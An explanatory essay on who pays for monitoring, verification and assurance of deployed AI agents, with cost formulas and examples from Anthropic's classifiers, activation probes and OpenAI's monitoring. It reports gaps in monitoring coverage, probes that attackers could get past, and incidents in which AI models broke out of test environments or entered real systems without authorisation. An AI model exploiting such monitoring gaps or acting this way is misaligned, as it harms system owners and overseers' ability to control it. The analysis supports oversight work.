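# Who pays for monitoring, verification and safety controls around deployed AI systems

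## What the controls around a deployed AI system are, and who could pay for them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It can look up an order, edit code, send an email or make a payment. Companies now use agents as coding assistants, in customer service and in office administration. An agent can mistakenly move money or delete a file before anyone checks, so companies put controls around it: limits on what it can reach, software that watches it, people who approve its riskier steps, records, tests, and sometimes an inspection by outsiders. These controls make up the *control layer*, which is everything placed around a deployed AI system to detect harmful or wrong behaviour, stop it, or prove that it is absent.

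All of these controls cost money or take someone's time. The main economic questions are what they cost, who has a reason to buy them, and who ends up paying, which is often not the buyer. A company that buys monitoring software may recover the cost through its prices. If it declines to buy the software, someone outside the company may bear the resulting loss.

### The parties

The *developer* trains the model and sells access to it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations. Other firms often stand between them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds companies that provide platforms for building agents and companies that supply tools for connecting agents to outside systems. Then there are the people who use the agent. One company can fill several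 of these roles, as Meta does when it runs its own AI on its own social network. Third parties, such as auditors and *evaluators* (outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's safety practices), neither make the system nor use it.

IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to specify in their contracts each supplier's obligations on security, performance and data protection. This is hard because deployers depend on controls they can't build themselves. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examine ten principles for managing the risks of agents and find a different division of labour under each. They conclude that no single actor controls the whole system.

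Economists have long studied a version of this situation, which they call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent (here a person or firm), cannot fully see what the agent knows or does, and so spends money on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this theory to AI and doubts that the usual remedies will work well, because AI agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an AI agent that appears to serve only its user may also serve developers, platforms or advertisers, which they call "shadow principals". If they are right, a deployer has some reason not to leave all the checking to the firm that sold it the model.

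### One agent and its controls

An online shop might buy access to a model and build an agent to handle refunds and account changes, such as a new email or delivery address. This example is invented but ordinary. A refund agent also appears in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for companies' product and engineering teams.

Permission limits apply first. Before the agent reads any messages, the shop decides which tools it can use. The agent might be allowed to read order histories and refund up to $100 to the card used for the purchase, but not to access payroll. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means the agent gets only the access its current task needs. Casper and colleagues divide this work among several firms: whoever builds the agent ties its permissions to the task, the deployer decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform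 supplies an isolated environment to run the agent in.

The shop then tests the agent. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly, and then rolling it out gradually, because nobody can foresee everything a live agent will encounter. The developer will normally have tested the underlying model already, but without knowing the shop's refund policy or how the shop's order database behaves. The developer's tests therefore don't replace the shop's, and both parties pay for testing. One round of testing also isn't enough indefinitely, because an agent that keeps information from one session to the next can drift away from the behaviour the shop approved.

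A *monitor* is software, often a smaller AI model, that reads the agent's inputs, actions or internal activity while the agent works and picks out suspect ones. A *flag* is an action the monitor marks for closer review, and a *false alarm* is a flag on a harmless action. In OpenAI's example, small models judge whether a customer's message is relevant and safe before the refund tool runs, and simple rules catch banned terms and overlong inputs. OpenAI also advises companies to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change data, whether the change can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Looking up an order would rate low. Changing an account's email address should probably rate high, although no money moves, because whoever controls the address can often take over the account.

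An agent that has gone wrong may also report inaccurately on itself, so Casper and colleagues want continuous monitoring to run independently of the agent. They leave open who should provide it. The developer could build it, the cloud platform could supply it, or a separate organisation could operate it, and who pays first would depend on which of them does.

The shop will want a person to decide on some actions. OpenAI gives cancelled orders, large refunds and payments as examples, at least until the company using the agent is confident in it. OpenAI also advises handing the conversation to a person when the agent has failed too many times. IMDA's list of checkpoints includes unusual behaviour as well, and IMDA suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as approval for any purchase above a certain sum.

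Human approval costs wages and becomes less reliable with repetition. A reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless refunds may not read the next one. Casper and colleagues report that Perplexity and Anthropic, two AI companies, both described this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability when the US government asked industry about the security of agents. IMDA recommends training reviewers and regularly auditing their approvals, which also costs money. The agency updated its framework in May 2026, and according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new material includes practices and case studies on automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system.

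Logs record what the customer wrote, which tools the agent called, what the results were, and who gave approval. A log can't stop anything by itself, but somebody can read it to raise an alarm, trace a false refund or settle a dispute. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out how the EU's AI Act treats recording and oversight separately for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. A shop with complete logs and nobody watching would still lack the oversight. The shop has to work out for itself whether its refund agent counts as high-risk.

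An outside audit is separate from the daily running of the agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the most demanding version, for developers of the most capable models. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and ongoing evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor at the shop would check more basic things: whether the $100 limit holds, whether reviewers read what they approve, and whether the logs have gaps. The shop's customers would learn fairly little about the refund agent from a clean audit of the developer.

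### When an account-recovery system failed

Meta's AI-assisted support system, which helped people regain access to locked Instagram accounts, is a real counterpart to the shop's agent. According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), a bug in account recovery between April 17 and May 31, 2026 may have let intruders reset passwords and enter other people's accounts. Meta counted 20,225 potentially affected accounts, which The Decoder reports as an upper limit in *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*.

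Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the AI tool worked as intended, but a separate piece of code failed to check that the email address supplied was the one on the account. If that is right, a monitor that watched only the AI model might not have detected anything unusual. The missing control was an ordinary comparison of two addresses, which suggests that controls have to cover the conventional software around the model as well as the model itself.

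Both Meta and its users bore the consequences of the failure. Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the reset links and began reviewing similar systems on its other platforms. Account holders had to choose new passwords, and the intruders may have seen their contact details, dates of birth and private messages. A reset password alone did not let intruders into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Users who had turned it on had in effect supplied a control themselves, and accepted some inconvenience at every login.

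### Monitoring, verification and assurance

Monitoring, verification and safety controls are different services, and the differences affect who would want to buy them, though people in the field often use the terms loosely.

*Monitoring* is watching behaviour. The shop's monitor might detect that the agent has issued forty refunds in ten minutes, or that one customer has asked for the same change in six wordings, though either pattern could be innocent.

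*Verification* is establishing whether a piece of work or a system meets a stated requirement. Examples include checking whether the customer returned the item, whether the refund equals the price paid, and whether an address is the one on the account. Such questions can be answered if somebody has stated the requirement and has access to the facts. The failure at Meta was one of verification. Other requirements are much harder to check, such as "the agent treats customers fairly" or a developer's claim that its model is safe.

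*Assurance* is a judgement that other people can rely on. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Communication distinguishes assurance from monitoring and verification. A shop can monitor its agent and verify refunds without telling anyone, and get the full benefit in prevented losses. Assurance is meant for others, such as a business customer deciding whether to sign, an insurer setting a premium, or a regulator.

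Many developers and deployers produce assurance about their own systems. *Independent assurance* comes from someone other than the system's developer or deployer. The UK government puts particular weight on it, partly because the public cares as much about who did the checking as how they did it. But third-party firms are a fairly small part of the British assurance market, which the government estimates at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. They also depend on the companies they examine for access to data, models and documents, which those companies may refuse on grounds of commercial confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. To address this, it proposes standard assurance levels that would show readers what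 they have to take on trust to accept an audit's conclusions. Whoever pays for the assurance can also influence it.

### Who could pay

There are seven candidates, and the last of them never agreed to pay anything.

| Payer | How the cost reaches them |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tests models and builds safeguards into the service it sells |
| Deployer | Buys monitors, employs reviewers, stores logs, commissions audits |
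| Customer | Pays higher prices, waits longer, goes through more checks |
| Insurer | Pays claims after a loss, and may fund or demand controls to reduce them |
| Taxpayer | Funds regulators, public testing bodies and grants |
| Donor | Funds non-profit evaluators and research |
| Injured outsider | Bears a loss that a control would have prevented |

Developers, deployers, customers and insurers trade with one another, so they can pass costs on to one another. A developer that spends more on testing may charge more for access to its model. A shop that uses the model may then raise its prices, and its customers may pay or go elsewhere. Taxpayers and donors pay when a government or a foundation decides that the market supplies too few controls. The British government, for instance, has set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking AI systems.

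The injured outsider has no contract with anybody in the chain. Suppose a thief takes over an account at the shop and uses it to trick the account holder's elderly uncle into sending money. The account holder is the shop's customer and can complain, demand compensation or leave, but the uncle has never bought anything there. His loss is an *external loss*, meaning harm to people who are neither seller nor buyer, which the seller and buyer therefore don't count as a cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a system can satisfy all ten of their principles and still leave risks to people uninvolved in the agent's operation, and they ask for more research on this.

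A control's *private benefit* is what it is worth to the company that buys it, and its *social benefit* is what it is worth to everyone, including that company. The two differ when the control prevents external losses. Suppose a second check on account changes would cost the shop $100,000 a year. Each year it would save the shop $70,000 in false refunds, compensation to customers and lost business, and it would save people like the uncle $90,000. (These figures are made up, and the $90,000 would be very hard to estimate in practice.) The social benefit is $160,000, which is $60,000 more than the check costs, but the private benefit is only $70,000, so buying the check would leave the shop $30,000 worse off. A shop that considers only its own accounts will not buy it, and the uncle and others like him will keep losing $90,000 a year.

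## What it costs to run the controls

The example assumed that the refund shop's extra check on account changes cost $100,000 a year. To get a real figure, a company has to add up several costs that depend on the agent's workload in different ways. It pays some before the agent starts serving customers and others each time the agent acts.

### The parts of the bill

A simple formula for the daily cost is:

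C = F + N × (m + f × r + d + b)

F is the fixed daily cost of the engineering, the written policy that the monitor enforces, the logging system and the attack tests, spread over the days they stay useful. N is the number of actions the agent takes in a day. The bracket is the cost of controlling an average action. Running the monitor on it costs m. The monitor flags a share f of all actions, and having a person review each flag costs r. The last two terms are d, the cost of delaying work, and b, the cost of blocking harmless work, such as a refund owed to an honest customer.

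If the agent takes twice as many actions, F stays the same and the company's total spending on the items in the bracket doubles. Logging belongs partly in F and partly in the bracket, because a company builds the logging system once but pays to store and process the records for as long as the agent runs. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) discuss a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and looking for compliance problems. They argue that the cost of storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would become impractical, and that the bank should choose what to log.

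Fixed costs are higher per action for small users. Anthropic paid people to attack one of its monitoring systems before relying on it, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that this took 1,736 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is about $104,000. Spread over a year, the testing would cost about 0.3 cents an action for a company whose agent takes 100,000 actions a day, and about 29 cents for one whose agent takes 1,000. Most small shops would probably not pay 29 cents to supervise an order lookup.

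Researchers have mostly measured m and f. The other terms depend on the business, and few people have published figures for them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which compares several monitors for agents, does not measure the costs of human review or blocked actions, so it makes no claim about whether deploying the monitors would be financially worthwhile.

### One monitor and 100,000 actions

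Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A monitor that costs $0.002 an action adds $200 a day. It catches 90% of the harmful actions, which is 9, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. A person then spends three minutes reviewing each flag, which costs $3 at $60 an hour, so reviewing all 1,009 or so costs about $3,027 a day. The daily total is about $3,227, and roughly 94% of it is wages. The review takes about 50 hours a day, enough to occupy six people full-time.

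Only one in 112 of the monitor's flags is for a harmful action. The monitor passes 99% of harmless actions, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so the 1% it flags by mistake far outnumber the harmful actions it catches.

Halving the monitor's false-alarm rate would save about $1,500 a day, while raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one flag and $3 to the daily bill. With one harmful action a day instead of ten, the bill would fall by only about $24, but the cost of each catch would rise from about $359 to about $3,560. With 1,000 harmful actions a day, nearly half the flags would be correct and each catch would cost less than $7.

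A company's false-alarm rate may also differ from the one it planned for. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used a sample of harmless cases to set alarm thresholds meant to keep false alarms under a chosen limit. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, the sample had 100 independent cases. The main monitor raised no false alarms in the test when the limit was 5%, but its false-alarm rate was 18.7% when the limit was 10%. For another set of tasks, the sample had only 23 cases, too few for the method to set any threshold. At the 18.7% rate, a company that had hired enough reviewers for 10% would need almost twice as many. If it monitored 100,000 actions a day and each flag cost $3 to review, it would pay about $56,000 a day instead of $30,000.

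### Adding a second monitor

Many companies put a slower, better monitor between the first one and the human reviewers, which engineers call a cascade. Suppose the second monitor costs $0.05 per flag and passes on 95% of the true flags it receives and 5% of the false ones.

| Per day | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor | $200 | $200 |
| Second monitor | none | $50 |
| Human review | $3,027 | $176 |
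| **Total** | **$3,227** | **$426** |
| Flags that reach a person | 1,009 | 59 |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | about 8.6 |
| Cost per harmful action caught | $359 | $50 |

The second monitor costs 25 times as much per item as the first, but it reads only about 1% of the actions. Reviewers now need about three hours instead of 50, and one flag in seven is correct.

The second monitor saves the company about $2,800 a day but lets through about 0.45 more harmful actions a day, or roughly one every other day. It is worth having if an average miss costs less than about $6,200. Above that, the company would do better to keep paying people to read all 1,009 flags. An average miss costs far less than $6,200 at a shop whose agent sometimes sends a wrong $100 refund, but it may cost more at a bank whose agent can wire money abroad.

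That calculation holds only if reviewers who read 1,009 flags recognise all 9 real ones, and approval fatigue makes that doubtful. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and 71% report burnout. The second monitor should ease the problem by sending reviewers far fewer false alarms. Sixty dollars an hour may also be too low. In the bank example, a reviewer has to know the field to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

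Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a cheaper first step, which is to monitor actions according to their risk. They complain that what gets monitored currently depends on engineering budgets. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 actions are order lookups that change nothing, and all 10 harmful actions fall among the other 20,000. If the company monitors only those 20,000, the single-monitor bill drops from about $3,227 to about $667, and the monitor catches just as many harmful actions. With both monitors, the bill drops to about $106. However, the company may sort its actions wrongly. For example, a lookup that reveals a customer's home address to a stranger changes nothing in the database, so the company would not monitor it.

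### Blocking without asking a person

A company can also have the monitor block whatever it flags. In the one-monitor example, this saves the whole $3,027 of review but blocks about 1,000 harmless actions a day, so blocking is cheaper than reviewing only if each blocked harmless action costs the company less than about $3. A person whose chat question is refused by mistake may rephrase it, but a customer who doesn't get a refund will probably call the shop, and the call alone might cost more than $3.

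Anthropic blocks conversations that involve a narrow set of very serious harms. Its "constitutional classifiers" are models trained on written rules to recognise and stop conversations about dangerous material, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). The researchers measured wrongful refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could easily have been half as large or 50% larger.

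Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, built the successor and ran it on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system reads real traffic and records what it would have done, without acting. They also rebuilt the first version and tested it alongside two intermediate designs:

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
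|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One larger classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The first version added 23.7% to the cost of inference. The final system adds about 0.8%, or about 1% according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The added cost fell very sharply in a year, and most of that drop seems real because computing cost is easy to measure.

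Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their rebuilt first version. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a more than sevenfold reduction, but the rebuilt version is the like-for-like comparison. At 100,000 requests a day, the final system would stop about 50, slightly more than the two-stage cascade would.

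The savings did not visibly weaken protection. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt first version. At the first version's rate, they would have found three or four in the final system, so luck could explain some of the difference.

Some of the savings came from the two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a classifier three times as expensive. If the small one costs 1 unit per exchange, a hundred exchanges cost 100 units for the first stage and 30 for the second. The first stage therefore makes up 77% of the total cost, so the obvious next saving was to replace it with something even cheaper. Before Anthropic added a first stage, a newer classifier and a better-organised pipeline had already cut the cost of the single larger classifier threefold.

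These rates may not hold for other kinds of harm. Few people chatting with an AI model ask anything that looks like a request for a nerve agent, which makes a low false-alarm rate easier to reach. But the refund agent's harmful actions look almost exactly like its harmless ones. Google DeepMind researchers had the same difficulty with hacking, where a criminal's request can closely resemble a security engineer's.

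### Monitors that reuse the model's own activity

A *probe* replaced the low-compute first stage. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A probe is a very small classifier trained to read them. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this for an open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of one). A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

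The activations also have to be copied out of the running model, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* timed this step on a small open model. Copying one layer caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and slowed it by 0.067% when it handled eight at a time. The copy took 4 to 41 megabytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. The timing does not include running the probe.

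In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of the service. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best probe was about as accurate as a monitor built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They then combined the two, letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Flash. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

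An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), found much smaller savings. Putting a probe in front of a strong language-model monitor typically gave equal performance at a half to a third of the cost. The savings from such a cascade depend on how often the probe is unsure and how much better the expensive monitor is, and both vary with the task.

Probes are cheap to run but can be expensive to maintain. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and that training on long texts raised the training cost more than tenfold. They designed new probes partly to avoid that expense, but determined attackers could still get past them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points to a further cost. A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and compressing or fine-tuning the model may change what its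 activations mean, so someone has to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. A monitor that reads only text is easier to move to another model. In the formula, a probe lowers m and raises F.

The cheap option, probing a model's activations, is also available mainly to whoever runs the model. A company that buys access to a closed model typically receives only text, not activations. It could run the text through an open model and probe that instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested this with an open model of 32 billion parameters and text from smaller models. Because the open model must process all the text again, the probe's cost advantage no longer directly applies. A deployer may therefore pay several times more than the model's developer would for a similar check, unless the developer offers the check as part of the service.

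### What developers spend on watching their own agents

Monitoring agents costs more than monitoring chat because a single task may run for hours and include thousands of tool calls, each of which can look harmless by itself.

OpenAI has published the clearest figure. It expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when models it was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers, though the share varies substantially by type of work. At the time, it covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all tool-using evaluations of models above a certain capability. For Astra, the most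 capable model, it also covered every other use with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, but it is unclear who will ultimately pay for it.

OpenAI's 20% is more than twenty times what Anthropic's weapons classifiers now add, though both companies use probes. The design of OpenAI's system probably explains much of the gap. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its stages as of October 2026. Probes screen activity first. A model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to examine the evidence. But the probes are so sensitive that OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic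 straight to the second stage. The probes therefore save nothing on that traffic, which the second-stage model reads at the end of every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes have passed, to find what the probes miss. The owner of a cascade normally learns nothing about harmful actions that the first monitor lets through, so some check of this kind is worth paying for. In the 100,000-action example, the second stage would check about 4,950 unflagged actions at $0.05 each. This would add about $247 a day to the $426 bill, an increase of more than half, excluding the cost of having people review the results. It would find a missed harmful action about once every three weeks.

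Anthropic has saved money by reviewing only a small sample of some of its internal traffic. The sampling rate is 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). In the example of 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, reviewers sampling at that rate would read 200 actions a day and find a harmful one about every 50 days. This would be enough to estimate how often an agent misbehaves over a year, but it would rarely help stop a particular incident. Anthropic's lightly sampled traffic included cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real systems without authorisation.

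A company can pay for full monitoring coverage and still not get it. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's earlier monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that the system may have failed to review about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it should have monitored between May and July.

### Delay and people on call

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work.

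A promise like that is expensive because somebody always has to be available. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, however few alerts arrive. The cost hardly changes with the number of actions, so it belongs in F even though it is spent on human review. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts reach a person only during working hours, except in its most advanced training, and that OpenAI had switched alerts off for internal coding traffic.

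Delay can also cost more than the controls themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that new safety requirements slow down the company's releases, and names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The formula is poorly suited to this kind of delay because its d is a small cost attached to each action, such as a customer waiting ten minutes for a refund. The two-week pause is one large cost that doesn't depend on how many actions the monitors flagged.

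### The price of the work itself

A control that costs $400 a day adds 80% to the cost of $500 of daily AI work, but less than 1% to the cost of $50,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how much AI a heavy user now consumes. In October, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, at the list prices that outside customers pay. A month earlier, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the figures were $1,500 and $11,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these list prices.

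At OpenAI's rate of 20%, monitoring would add roughly $480 a day to the median researcher's $2,400. At about 0.8%, the rate for Anthropic's latest classifiers, it would add about $20. The comparison is rough because neither rate comes from this kind of use. OpenAI's is an average across training and evaluation work, and Anthropic's comes from looking for one category of harm in conversations. Still, the rates suggest that the computing cost of monitoring ranges from negligible to noticeable and is well below the cost of the work.

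Human review is harder to afford. A reviewer at $60 an hour costs $480 for an eight-hour day and, at three minutes per flag, can review 160 flags. That might be plenty for a median researcher's agents. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost ten times as much AI, so with the same monitors their agents would raise almost ten times as many flags. The company would need to hire nearly ten reviewers for that researcher, or find monitors that raise about a tenth as many flags.

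The review workload also grows over time as use rises. Median use rose by about 62% between September and October. If the number of actions rose in step, the flag rate would have had to fall by about 38% that month to keep the reviewers' hours constant. A company can achieve a drop like that once by adding a second monitor, as in the example. To do so every month, it would need the cost of checking each action to keep falling about as fast as its use of AI grows.

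## Whether checking gets cheaper as fast as doing the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu doubt that the cost of checking will fall as fast as the use of AI grows. They expect computing power to make AI work very cheap, while checking will still depend on experienced people, who are scarce and take years to train. As a result, they expect companies to use more and more unchecked work.

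The paper is theoretical, and none of the parameters in its equations are estimated from data, so it can show how such a problem would arise but not how large it would be. The three researchers also use "verification" broadly, to mean any check on whether the work did what people wanted, even if nobody had written the requirement down.

### A model with two costs

The model lines up all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1), and gives each task two costs:

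cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, so doubling K halves the cost of automating each task. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the *feedback latency*, the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right. A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, but an investor in start-ups may wait years. Long waits are expensive even when the inspection is short, because somebody remains responsible for any undetected error. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

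A company automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage, w. It can afford to check the task when the cost to verify is below B, the most it would pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four regimes. The task counts below are invented and add up to 100.

| Regime | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | 30 |
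| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | 10 |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | 30 |

Agents can cheaply do 60 of these tasks, and people can afford to check 40. The difference, 20 tasks or 0.2, is the *measurability gap*. It understates the danger here because 10 of the tasks people can check are ones agents can't do cheaply, so agents would do 30 tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat the gap as a rough gauge.

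They then calculate how much bad work gets through:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ (tau) measures how well the agents' work matches what people want, from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 hours of work a day, people check half of it, and τ is 0.9, then X is 50 hours a day of work that looks finished but isn't what anybody wanted. The paper's examples include a codebase that passes every test but has a hidden security flaw, and an investment fund with steady returns and a hidden risk that eventually causes it to collapse.

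If the agents' work grows to 4,000 hours a day and the checkers double their output to 1,000, X rises to 300 hours, even though the agents are no worse than before. To keep X at 50, τ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.983.

Checking capacity could also shrink. People gain experience by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, but somebody has to pay for it. Experts who correct an agent's work also produce training data, which helps the next agent take over more of their tasks.

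Some of the pessimism comes from how the paper defines its terms. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test, it counts as execution in the model. Only checks that still need a person count as checking, which helps explain why checking stays expensive. The paper also doesn't settle how to treat wages. In the core model, losing experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, and each check costs more as experience grows. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experience would make checking cheaper.

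The model allows checking to get cheaper, since better tools could shorten t. Whether they will shorten it as fast as computing power grows is an empirical question.

### How long a check can take

Suppose a task takes a person h hours, and an agent succeeds at it with probability p. Someone spends v hours checking the result and, if the agent failed, does the task by hand. The average human time is v for the check plus (1 − p) × h for redoing failures. This is less than h, the time without an agent, only when:

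v < p × h

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a person has to redo the failed tasks, checking the agents' work saves time on average only when the check takes less than the success rate multiplied by the task's length. For a three-hour task, that limit rose from about 0.7 hours to about 1.4. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, so the limit for a six-hour task rose from about 0.8 hours to 2.1.

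The limit also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If those rates hold for three-hour tasks, a monitoring task leaves almost 2.4 hours for checking and a coding task leaves 45 minutes. A reviewer who has to understand unfamiliar code before approving it could easily need more than 45 minutes.

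A half-hour check is within the limit in both months, but delegating a three-hour task would have saved an average of only 11 minutes in March, compared with 53 minutes in October. If the agent never failed and the company kept checking anyway, delegation would save two and a half hours. The half-hour check would be the only human work left, so only a faster check could save more time.

The rule leaves out the price of the agent and the time it takes to write instructions, and it assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase in success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If they have learned to delegate the easier ones, agents may have improved less on any given task than the doubling suggests.

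The most doubtful assumption is that checks are accurate, meaning that the checker catches every failure and never rejects good work. Suppose instead that the checker misses a share q of failures, and that each missed failure later costs the company L hours (L now stands for a loss, not for agent labour). The limit becomes:

v < p × h − (1 − p) × q × (L − h)

If checkers miss a fifth of failures and each miss wastes ten hours, the October limit on checking time for a three-hour task falls from 1.4 hours to about 0.6. At March's success rate the limit is below zero, so delegating would waste time even if checking took none. Checkers could realistically miss failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because their work can look complete but contain mistakes that take substantial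 effort to correct.

Meanwhile, the amount of work to check has grown much faster than the time allowed for each check. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent a full working day, every day, only on checking would have had nearly two hours for each hour of agent activity in May and about ten minutes in October. Not every hour of agent activity needs the same scrutiny, but a researcher who used to read everything no longer can.

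### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs about software are the best evidence that checking can become cheap. In *formal verification*, someone states precisely what a program must do, and a proof shows that it does so for every input the statement covers. Finding a proof may take a long search, but a fairly small program can check it by confirming that each step follows from the ones before.

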